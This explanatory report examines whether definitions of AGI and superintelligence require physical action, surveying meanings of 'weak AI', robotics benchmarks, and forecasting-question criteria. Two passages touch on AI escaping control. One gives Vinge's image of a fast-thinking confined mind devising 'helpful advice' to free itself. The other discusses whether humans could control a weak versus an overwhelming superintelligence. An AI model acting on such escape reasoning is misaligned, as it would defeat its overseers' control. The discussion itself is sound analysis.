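# Must a weak general or superintelligent AI be able to act in the physical world?

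## What is being asked, and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system roughly as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. A superintelligence far exceeds the best people in nearly all the domains its definition covers. Neither description specifies which tasks count. Some definitions count only cognitive tasks, whose result is information, such as a proof, a contract or a working program. Others also count physical tasks, which are complete only when matter has moved or changed, such as frying an egg or assembling a model car. Two forecasters can therefore agree on what existing AI systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

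Suppose a system outperforms experts at mathematics, law and programming but cannot tie a knot. One reason to call it general is that a mathematician who lost the use of her hands would still be generally intelligent, and the system covers more subjects than she does. One reason not to is that most schoolchildren can tie a shoelace. As for superintelligence, the phrase "nearly all" allows for an occasional gap, so failing only at knots would not rule the system out. But a system that cannot handle rope probably cannot wire a house, set a bone or change a tyre either, and such work fills a large part of many people's days. The answer depends largely on whether manual work counts as one domain or several hundred.

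*TWISTED-RL* (Freund, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) calls robotic knot-tying a fundamental challenge, because rope deforms as the robot handles it and the knot strictly constrains which strand passes over which. *RoboHitch* (2026) describes a one-armed robot that tied hitch knots in 42 of 50 trials with the rope used in its training, but in none of five with a stiffer polypropylene rope. That robot has the skill that the imagined expert lacks, but nobody would call it general.

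### Five meanings of "weak"

Some forecasting questions and polls use "weak" for a version of AGI or superintelligence that does not have to act in the physical world. The word already had several other meanings in this field.

The oldest sense of "weak AI" concerns minds, not abilities. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle gave the name weak AI to the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind. He set out to refute strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. He later wrote, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Chinese room*, that under weak AI the correct simulation is only a model of the mind. Searle's argument imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room, matching Chinese symbols by rules written in English. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he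 still understands none of them. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules doesn't understand them either. Weakness in this sense therefore doesn't limit performance, and a system that beat every expert at everything could still be, for Searle, only a simulation.

Other people then began using "strong AI" in a different sense. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, some writers use it more or less interchangeably with AGI or human-level AI. "Weak AI" accordingly came to mean something closer to narrow AI, a system that is good at one kind of job, such as playing board games or driving. The hitch-tying robot is weak in this sense. The expert in mathematics, law and programming is not obviously weak, although someone who counts manual work as a large share of all tasks might call it a very broad specialist.

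A third meaning of "weak" is about speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, prisoners like this could surely devise "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge called this fast-thinking form "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never produce one human insight even if it were greatly sped up and had a thousand years of experience.

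The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) relayed the same distinction in a mailing-list post, calling the two kinds weak and strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence meant a human-like brain running at a faster clock speed, perhaps a person uploaded to a computer. He doubted that the distinction was clear-cut. If a strong superintelligence is computable, he argued, humans with enough time and resources could in principle do everything it does by working through its program step by step. But he allowed that its advantage in processing power might in practice be so great that "qualitatively superior" would be the least misleading description. His doubt has some force against the dog example, since people can follow written instructions and dogs cannot. Still, like the man in Searle's room, people who carried out the steps need not understand the answers they produced.

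Being "weak" in this speed sense is separate from being unable to act physically. The two are easy to confuse because Vinge's prisoner can act only by giving advice, but he would be just as "weak" if his masters gave him a robot body.

More recently, some writers on AI risk have used "weak superintelligence" for a system that is only somewhat better than the best humans, perhaps unevenly so. They distinguish it from "overwhelming superintelligence", a system that could out-plan humanity as a whole, because the dangers differ: people might keep control of the first but would have little hope of controlling the second. One objection is that "superintelligence" alone always suggested an enormous gap over humans, and that people who use it that way should not let marketers redefine it. Another is that whether a system overwhelms its opponents depends on their defences as well as its intelligence.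 Access to equipment also matters, since a system in charge of a factory might need less intelligence to become independent of people than one that starts with almost nothing.

The remaining meaning of "weak" is exemption from physical action, and this report uses "weak AGI" and "weak superintelligence" in that sense from here on. A weak AGI meets the standard for AGI without having to act physically, and the same goes for weak superintelligence. A system that meets the rest of the standard and can also act physically still qualifies.

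A system can be weak in one of these senses but not in another. An uploaded lawyer's mind that runs a thousand times faster than before and controls a dexterous robot body is weak in the speed sense, but it doesn't need the exemption for physical tasks. A machine of wholly unfamiliar design that outputs only text, but proves theorems no human could have found at any speed, may be strong by Vinge's standard and overwhelmingly capable in its field. It still qualifies as a superintelligence only if the test excludes physical tasks. A claim that weak superintelligence is close, or that people could keep it under control, is hardly worth disputing until the speaker says which meaning of "weak" they intend.

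### A scale of action

"Acting physically" is vague as well. A system's interface is the set of channels through which it receives observations and sends out actions, and several kinds of channel end in moved matter:

1. Answering in text. The system returns words and people decide what to do about them. Vinge's prisoner is at this end of the scale.
2. Operating a computer. The system writes and runs programs, sends messages, spends money. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions.
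3. Running machines through a computer. A medical system might administer treatment through connected devices instead of suggesting a diagnosis to a physician. Factories and power stations belong here too.
4. Getting people to act. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can pay people for errands. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies were low. The company Andon Labs has gone further and put agents in charge of shops and cafés. When its café needed a barista, as Fortune (2026) reported, the lead agent posted the job, screened the résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.
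5. Controlling a robot body. Here the system drives the actuators itself, an actuator being any device that turns a signal into movement, such as a motor or a gripper.

The list runs roughly from acting through words to acting through a body, but a later place in the list doesn't necessarily mean more power. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* contains a grid that separates the two. One axis is the environment, which may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent reaches the physical world only through human intermediaries. The other axis is how much the agent can change in that environment. An agent with slight impact in a physical environment scores three out of five, the same as an agent with intermediate impact that works through people. The top score includes both fully autonomous humanoid robots and controllers of critical infrastructure. The paper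 acknowledges that these scores are heuristics, and nobody measured them. The distinction holds without them, since a program with nothing like a hand can open the gates of a dam and move far more matter than a robot that ties a shoelace.

Anyone who makes physical ability part of the definition has to say which ways of acting count. The imagined expert, for example, could get the knot tied by deciding to hire a sailor and paying the fee, but the skill would be the sailor's.

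### Lacking a body and lacking the skill to use one

A machine that "cannot tie a knot" may lack either the means or the skill. A sailor with both arms in plaster lacks the means to tie a bowline, but she can talk a child through it. Someone with two good hands who has never learned the knot lacks the skill.

An AI can fail at a physical task because it lacks a robot or because it lacks the skill to use one. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports an example of each from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In August 2025, two teams of employees, none of them robotics experts, attempted a set of tasks with an off-the-shelf robot dog, one team with help from a Claude model and one without. Five of the tasks were to connect to the robot's camera, connect to its laser sensor, write a program to control it, track its path and detect a beach ball. The team with Claude took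 264 minutes to finish these five, and the team without it never finished them all. Ilie, Freeman and Troy later plugged a laptop running a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, into the robot dog, and it finished the five in about 12 minutes on average. For those tasks, the newer model had lacked only a robot. The earlier model lacked skill, since it got stuck connecting to the robot when it tried alone.

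Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it lacked the control to get it all the way there. People steering the same robot by hand managed it after some practice, by seeing where the ball had gone and correcting the next push. The employees who tried to write a program for the job also failed, though a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. Ilie and colleagues predict that current models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software. None of the tasks involved low-level control of the joints, the hardest layer of robotics.

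The same split appears when people do the physical work for an AI. At an Andon Labs café in Stockholm, according to the company's account on the blog of the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could do the physical work, but the AI lacked a working knowledge of kitchens. This is arguably a cognitive failing, which should count even under a definition that includes no physical tasks.

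Skill in using a body is made up of several abilities. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models control of simulated robot arms and 90 puzzles, including untying knots and threading ropes through holes. The models tried each puzzle under both generous and realistic conditions. Under the generous conditions, they could read the exact state of the simulation and restart as often as they liked. Under the realistic conditions, they had cameras, joint readings and contact forces, and a single attempt. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 86% of the puzzles under the generous conditions and 43% under the realistic ones. Its score fell from 62% to 51% on the untangling puzzles, but from 88% to 30% on threading. The models had the same arms under both conditions, so lacking a body cannot explain the lower scores.

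To find out what caused the failures, Wang and colleagues took 15 puzzles that Astra had solved under the generous conditions but failed under the realistic ones, and gave it back the exact positions of the parts, their exact shapes, or both. Positions alone raised its success rate by 4 percentage points, shapes alone by 13, and both together by 36, from 24% to 60%. So a good deal of Astra's difficulty was in working out the parts' shapes and positions. The simulator also helped the arms grip rigid parts, so the same puzzles would probably be harder for a physical robot.

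Some tests of reasoning about knots don't require hands. *Knot So Simple* (Chen and Artzi, 2025) simulates a rope on which a program applies force directly to any point it chooses, with no gripper to control. The program still has to see the crossings and plan the moves. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) poses some of its problems as questions about pictures, such as whether a loop is truly knotted or only looks tangled. Astra answered 62% of these correctly, compared with 14% expected from guessing. In a companion puzzle, the model moves plugs around a grid until none of the ropes between them cross. Astra succeeded about 21% of the time, and random moves about 3%. Astra chose those moves step by step, whereas in *RoboARC* it could write its own programs for about three hours, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The low score on the grid is still a failure of planning,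 which hands would not fix. People are not a reliable standard for this kind of reasoning either. *MindTopo* cites psychological work by Croom and Firestone in which people reasoned about knots far worse than they perceived them.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main views about a system like the expert that cannot tie a knot. The first is that cognitive tasks are enough, so the expert may well be general or even superintelligent. The second is that generality includes physical work, so the expert is neither. The third covers intermediate positions, which require some physical ability, or the capacity to acquire it, but not the whole range of manual work. The fourth and most radical is that intelligence itself needs a body, so a bodiless expert either could not exist or would understand less than its answers suggest. The views differ on whether physical skill can be separated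 from thinking and on how much a system without a body can bring about.

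## Forecasting questions and polls that separate weak from full systems

Disputes over what AGI means matter in practice when people forecast its arrival, because someone has to decide later whether it has arrived. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, combines users' estimates of when an event will happen into a community forecast. Users forecast when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI system in one long-running question, and the first "general" one in another. Nearly 2,000 people have made forecasts on each question.

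Only the general question includes a physical task. Even so, the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide when and how a question closes, don't support reading the gap between the two forecasts as the time robots will need to catch up with the rest of AI.

### What a "weakly general" system has to do

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, omitted "weakly" from the title. Surveys of AI researchers had produced dates many decades apart, and Anthony hoped that forecasters could narrow the range. He conceded that AGI is hard to define precisely, so he based his definition on established tests. He also said the definition set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question,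 about machines matching humans in an adversarial test.

To qualify, a single software system must meet four criteria:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversing with both. The standard is that of the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for a program that could pass as human in typed conversation.
2. It scores at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by everyday knowledge. In "the rope would not go through the ring because it was too thick", "it" means the rope. If the last word is "narrow", it means the ring.
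3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. It sees only the screen and uses the standard controls.

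Anthony described all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. That seems inconsistent with the SAT criterion, since three-quarters of students score below the 75th percentile by definition. He also required the system to be "unified", meaning, for example, that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees while playing the game. He wanted to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, each built for one of the tests.

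Nothing on this list requires a system to act in the physical world, but the video game does require it to act in a simulated one. The player of Montezuma's Revenge steers an explorer through underground rooms, climbing ladders, timing jumps and carrying keys to locked doors. A system that only gave advice, like Vinge's prisoner, would not qualify, however good its advice.

Montezuma's Revenge may be a large part of what keeps the question open. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the game and the "unified" requirement. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025, which has now passed. The SAT criterion could also be hard to meet, because a model trained on much of the public web has probably read more than the nine SAT exams allowed.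 Its developer would have to filter them out and show that it had done so. Few companies have a commercial reason to do this, but the question closes only when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies.

The word "weakly" was probably added to the title to distinguish this question from the harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened that August. The timing is uncertain because Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) had already opened in May, so either "weak" was in use by then or somebody later edited that title as well. Either way, "weak" on Metaculus means a generally lower standard, and the lack of a physical task is only one part of it.

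### What the "general" question adds

A mirror of the general question on Manifold reproduces its criteria. They compare with the weakly general ones as follows:

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Who could meet the criteria | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Turing test at the Loebner Silver standard | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
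| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average across a wide range of subject exams |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | 90% of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Action | Exploring the 24 rooms of a video game | Assembling a 1:8 scale model car |

The system must autonomously assemble a model of the Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent kit, at least once, using instructions written for people. It must do this "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so it needs the skill but not a body of its own.

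In the adversarial Turing test, the judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to try to unmask the machine. They can send pictures and recordings to test how well it handles images and sound as well as text. The exams and programming problems come from datasets by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues. Hardly anybody could average 90% across so many exam subjects, even though each criterion is supposed to be one that some people can meet.

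These criteria are harder than the weakly general ones but don't include them. Under the two definitions, a system that builds the Ferrari, passes the two-hour conversation and excels at the exams, but needs 300 hours to learn Montezuma's Revenge, would count as general but not as weakly general. So would a system that met the harder criteria but had trained on a dozen SAT exams.

The general criteria also changed while people were forecasting, so forecasts from different years are for slightly different events. The question opened in August 2020, but Hendrycks and his colleagues published the exam dataset in September, and the text specifies a "circa-2021" model car, so someone must have rewritten the list after the question opened. The Manifold mirror also requires at least 75% accuracy in every exam subject, a condition that no longer appears in the February 2026 version in Longterm Wiki's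 *Metaculus Question*. Under the later wording, a system that does badly in one subject can make up for it in the others.

### Why the gap does not measure robotics

In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. A median here is the date by which forecasters, taken together, consider the event as likely as not to have happened. Copies of the site from the previous twelve months allow a comparison:

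| Date of the forecasts | Weakly general | General | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | About 5 years 8 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | About 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 3 years 2 months |

The gap shrank by two and a half years in one year. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, but they may equally have become more optimistic about the adversarial Turing test, which would also shorten the gap. The gap may therefore reflect more than the lag of robotics.

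The medians alone cannot show how much the physical task delays the forecast date. Suppose forecasters see a 60% chance that some system will have met the three non-physical criteria by November 2030, and an 83% chance that such a system could also build the car by then. The chance of both is about 50%, which puts the median in November 2030. If the two figures are swapped, the median stays the same, but the car becomes the main obstacle instead of a minor one. A third question, identical to the general one but without the car, would separate the two cases. The difference between its median and the general question's would be the delay due to the physical task.

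The car may be a serious obstacle. GPT-6 Astra struggled to thread ropes through holes in the *RoboARC* experiments, and fitting small parts into a model car demands similar precision. The exams and programming problems are several years old and are probably easier by now. The main rival explanation for the gap is therefore the adversarial Turing test. Its difficulty depends heavily on the judges, since a patient expert would catch a machine that might fool a casual judge for two hours.

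The two questions also resolve differently. A panel of the question's author and two AI experts can rule on the weakly general question only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. For the general question, a vote by such a panel is enough, without a demonstration or a developer's statement. This could make the date for the general question earlier and narrow the gap between the two dates for a reason unrelated to the conversation or car tasks.

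The weakly general forecast has changed little overall in two years. The median was April 2028 in September 2024. By the end of August 2025 it was 19 April 2027, according to Metaculus, and by June 2026 it had moved back to June 2028. It is now September 2027. AI systems improved a great deal over this period, so if forecasters thought the date depended mainly on better systems, they should have moved it much earlier. They may instead be guessing when someone will decide to run the tests.

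A quarter of the probability in the October 2026 forecast falls before 23 September 2026, a date that has already passed. This may not be a mistake, because the official arrival date is the day a qualifying system's capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later. An existing system could therefore still be ruled the first. Some of that probability may also come from old forecasts that people never updated.

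### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Two more Metaculus questions count the months from the arrival of weak AGI. In May 2020, Matthew Barnett asked how many months would pass before the first superintelligent oracle. In writing on AI, "oracle" generally means a system that only answers questions. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the user casens asked the same about the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025, the medians were 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.6 months for the superintelligent AI.

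The definition of superintelligent AI includes physical tasks. The system must match or surpass the best humans at any task people could perform in 2021. Examples include professional sports and preparing and serving food, as well as psychotherapy, original art, software design and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize.

A superintelligent AI need not do all this with one body, or even by itself. It may design "sub-agents", such as one robot that beats professional footballers and another that operates on brains. It also does not need every skill in advance, as long as it can learn or invent any of them in less than seven days, with access to the internet and to resources like those of other AI systems of its time. A program with no body could therefore qualify through its ability to design robots. It is less clear whether someone would have to build the football robot within the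 week. If a convincing design is enough, the physical requirement mainly tests engineering knowledge. Otherwise, the result also depends on manufacturing and delivery times, which intelligence can shorten only so far.

The ten-month difference between the medians measures robotics no better than the gap between the two AGI forecasts does. Psychotherapy and software design need no robot, but psychotherapy requires a system to work with people over many sessions, and software design requires it to build something and repair it when it fails. An oracle could answer every question it was asked without doing either. The difference therefore reflects the ability to act at all, as well as the ability to act physically.

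The forecasts also fit together badly. The superintelligent AI described could answer questions as well as the best experts. If that would also make it a superintelligent oracle, the oracle can't arrive later, and each percentile of the oracle forecast should be at least as early as the same percentile of the superintelligent AI forecast. The medians are in the right order, but in late October 2025 forecasters gave the oracle a 25% chance of taking more than 159 months, while the corresponding figure for the superintelligent AI was 135 months, according to a copy of Anthony's question from the same week. The two questions had different participants, about 240 for the oracle and 330 for the superintelligent AI. Inconsistencies this large make it very unreliable to subtract one forecast from the other.

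There is a similar tension with the date for general AI. By October 2026, the Metaculus median for superintelligent AI had fallen to 28.1 months after weak AGI. Adding this to the September 2027 date for weak AGI gives January 2030. A system able to do anything a person can do would then arrive ten months before the first system that can assemble a model Ferrari and pass the other general tests. Medians don't simply add up, and because both forecasts have long tails of late dates, a proper combination would probably give a later date. Still, quoting these figures as a single timeline combines different groups' guesses about loosely related events.

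If nobody tests a model on Montezuma's Revenge until long after models can pass that test, superintelligence could arrive soon after the official date of weak AGI, or even before it. In late 2024, forecasters on Barnett's question gave a 3.9% chance that the interval between the two would be less than about a day, and a 16.1% chance that it would be more than 30 years.

On the same platform, Haifisch asked, *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* In September 2024, the community gave the oracle a 77% chance of coming first. This question avoids the starting-point problem because its answer does not depend on when weak AGI officially arrived. It still doesn't isolate the effect of being able to act physically, because a general superintelligence would differ from an oracle in other ways too.

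### Polls that leave AGI undefined

Steve Sokolowski, a user of Manifold, objected that other prediction markets rely on arbitrary criteria chosen by one person, so he based his own market on the opinions of the site's users. A monthly poll asks them whether anyone has achieved weak AGI. It does not define AGI and specifies only that a "weak" system need not physically manipulate the world. Sokolowski also planned a poll with nearly identical wording, starting in September 2024, on whether weak superintelligence exists.

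Sokolowski's market is a bet on the time between the two majorities, counted from the first month when more people answer yes than no to the AGI poll. The market resolves to no if seven or more months pass before the superintelligence poll also has a majority for yes. It resolves to yes if the gap is shorter or if superintelligence wins its majority first, which he called a contradiction. When he created the market, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed, and a trend line through the polls pointed to a majority in February 2025.

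In the Manifold polls, unlike the Metaculus questions, "weak" means only that the system does not have to act in the physical world. But each voter must supply the rest of the definition. One may vote yes because a chatbot helps with every school subject, and another may vote no because it cannot run a business for a year, without either being wrong about what the systems can do. Yes votes could reach a majority because AI had improved or because voters had adopted a looser definition, and the percentage alone would not show which.

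Another Manifold market, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, deals with this through an annual poll, because nobody knows which of the many proposed criteria people will adopt or how their understanding of "general" will change. If AGI means whatever most people come to call AGI, a poll is the right method, but it should sample the people who use the word. A survey of experts at least starts from a list of people to ask, whereas Manifold's voters are self-selected, and people who enjoy betting on AI are hardly typical even of those who follow it.

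Sokolowski's design has further weaknesses. People who have bet on the market can vote in the polls that decide it, so a few determined traders could move a close result. If 100 people vote and the wider group is evenly divided, a swing of five percentage points between months would be unremarkable, so a market triggered by the *first* month with a majority may start its countdown because of chance. The trend line depends on the remaining sceptics changing their minds as readily as those who already have, but the people who hold out longest probably have the strictest idea of AGI.

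A monthly poll can still be useful. If much the same people vote each time, a steady rise means that AI systems are meeting more of their private definitions. Any difference between the two polls would show how many voters think that AI has matched people without far surpassing them.

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* shows how much depends on the missing definition. It defines AGI as a system that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can and, like the poll, does not mention physical work. In May 2026 traders gave AGI a 3% chance of arriving before 2027, although about two years earlier a third of the poll's respondents had considered weak AGI already achieved. These figures are not directly comparable, because one is a probability and the other a share of voters, and the two groups may overlap very little. But since both groups set physical work aside, something else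 must explain such a wide disagreement, most likely the requirement that AGI be able to perform "any" intellectual task.

### Whether a list of tasks can show generality

Critics of the Metaculus questions argue that neither list of criteria tests for the generality named in its title. Three of the four weakly general criteria are narrow tasks, and the wording allows a developer to train an existing model specifically on Winograd schemas, SAT-style mathematics and an Atari game. The result would be a single network that could talk about what it was doing, so it would technically count as "unified", but it might be no better at anything else. The same complaint applies to the general list, since a developer can also prepare a system for exams, programming problems and a car kit. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to develop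 new abilities on its own, would satisfy the criteria. Traders in this very small market gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

Andy Matuschak, a researcher who publishes his working notes, has the opposite complaint. He remarks that a Metaculus list that includes the model assembly seems to describe a weak superintelligence rather than an AGI. The two complaints are compatible because the general list requires scores on a few tests that almost no individual could achieve, and it measures nothing else. A system could outperform nearly everyone on those tests and still fail at an unfamiliar job.

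The defence of such lists is that forecasters need something they can check, and it is much easier to agree on whether a model Ferrari has been assembled than on whether a system is "truly general". If a question asked only about the latter, forecasters would have to predict the opinion of whoever made the ruling. The market on whether the general question is too weak has this defect, since it depends on how its creator feels. To avoid the problem, the market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required industry experts to agree, but a trader refused to take part, saying that such experts are biased.

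Defenders can add that the items on a list, such as assembling a toy car, are only indicators of general intelligence. They infer that a single system able to converse, reason, program and build would probably have acquired many other abilities on the way. That inference is reasonable if the system's developers had broader aims, but poor if they trained it to pass the tests on the list. Anthony's "unified" clause is meant to protect the inference, but it covers how the parts of a system fit together, not how developers train it.

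The adversarial Turing test is the general list's best protection against systems trained only for the other tests, because nobody can prepare for everything a judge might ask. In two hours, a judge can invent a game and ask the other party to learn it, or send a photograph of a half-tied knot and ask what to do next. This is the broadest test on the list, and it doesn't require a body. The only physical test is much narrower. The question names the kit in advance, so a developer could rehearse that one assembly until a robot got it right. Metaculus could make this harder by choosing the kit after the developer had submitted the system, and the result would be just as easy to check.

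## The view that cognitive tasks are enough

Most definitions of AGI count only cognitive tasks, so a system that outperforms experts at mathematics and law could qualify without being able to tie a knot. Writers were defining machine intelligence this way decades before anyone used the term AGI, though few explained why.

### Where the limit comes from

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which the judge and the players communicate only by typed messages. He wrote that one advantage of the test was that it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The players may boast about their strength, but the judge can't ask them to demonstrate it. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

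Turing's examples of beauty and running speed are easy to classify as non-cognitive, because neither takes much thought. They don't settle whether tying a knot, which takes planning and constant correction, is a cognitive task. Later in the paper he suggested teaching a machine like a child, and said we need not worry much about its lack of legs or eyes. His evidence was Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but received an education because she and her teacher could communicate. But Keller learned her first words by touch, as her teacher spelled them into her hand, so her case doesn't show that a person could learn without a body.

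In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He gave no reason for leaving out manual activities, but his argument didn't depend on them. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, though Good's definition doesn't specify who would build them.

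In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious, but he didn't argue for the word "cognitive". The word limits the kind of performance and not the domains, so surgery can still be a domain of interest. A system would have to surpass surgeons at diagnosing the patient and planning the operation, but it wouldn't have to do the cutting.

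Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, applies the limit to the domains instead. He requires a system to be far better than every human "across all cognitive domains" or, where that is impossible, as in noughts and crosses, to perform as well as possible. He doesn't list the domains, so it is unclear whether surgery is one of them, and he gives no reason for the limit.

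One of his other requirements suggests a reason, however. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence can't bring about every outcome, but that no human should be able to think of a plan that would serve its goals better than the one it follows. The comparison assumes that the human has the same resources and options as the system. A machine without hands can leave a knot untied and still meet the requirement, because a person without hands or helpers couldn't tie it either. A machine with a robot arm falls short if a human operator could use the arm better.

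### Grading performance on non-physical tasks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) turned the cognitive view into a grading scheme. The paper reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests, including one from Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI and described it as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Morris and colleagues point out that this definition does not specify which tasks or which people.

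Their scheme grades systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). A "competent" AGI performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A general system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent writers.

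According to Morris and colleagues, physical ability makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it. The tasks they count towards generality are all non-physical. These tasks must include learning new skills, and the paper also stresses knowing when to ask for help.

The paper offers several considerations for this view. Most definitions already focus on non-physical tasks, which is evidence of how people use the term but not of whether that usage is sensible. Robots also lag behind other AI, but that would be a bad reason on its own, since we would learn little about systems from a test that dropped every task they kept failing. A better consideration is that a body may be necessary for acquiring the knowledge behind some cognitive tasks. In that case, developers would have to give a system a body to reach AGI, but the test of whether they had reached it could stay the same. This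 fits another of the paper's principles, that of judging systems by what they can do and not by the processes behind it.

The scheme has nowhere to record the extra generality that physical ability is supposed to bring. It has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, and the general column covers only non-physical tasks. If two general systems are equally good at cognitive work and one can also cook, both get the same grade. Physical skills can still count in the narrow column, where Morris and colleagues would probably class a fully self-driving car as exceptional or superhuman AI.

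The paper doesn't supply a set of tasks or a pass mark. Its writers expect that an AGI would have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not all of them, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. Another way to accommodate a system that can't tie knots, then, is to include physical tasks and let the system fail them, as long as there are few enough. But the system would fail the test if manual work made up a third of the list, so the problem of how to count domains remains.

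### Scoring ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure abilities instead of sampling tasks. They define an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as skilled and wide-ranging as a well-educated adult's. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They select ten broad abilities and weight each at 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

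| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2% | 4% |
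| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple cognitive tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, so the published scores are for systems well behind the current ones.

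Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and the sense of touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This reason is clearer than any given in *Levels of AGI*, and it is a good reason not to mark a system down for a weak gripper. But motor skill is not a property of the gripper. Two pianists can play the same piano very differently because their skill differs.

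The ten abilities don't entirely avoid motor skill either. One percentage point depends on moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. Another depends on keeping a musical beat, for example by playing or humming along, and three more on how natural the system's voice sounds and how smoothly it converses. People do all of these by controlling muscles. One question, about which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, tests the thinking in a manual task without the hand movement. In practice, the line seems to run between outputs that a computer can produce by itself and outputs that need extra machinery, which is convenient but not quite the same as the line between mind and body.

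How much the omission matters depends on how one combines the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding them up, because a system can then make up for having no long-term memory by excelling at mathematics. He instead raises each score to a power *p*, takes the mean, and then takes the *p*th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give more weight to the weakest scores. The limit at *p* = 0 is the geometric mean, and *p* = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any single score is. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5, whose ordinary average he gives as 58%, scores 24% on this measure, and GPT-4 scores 7%.

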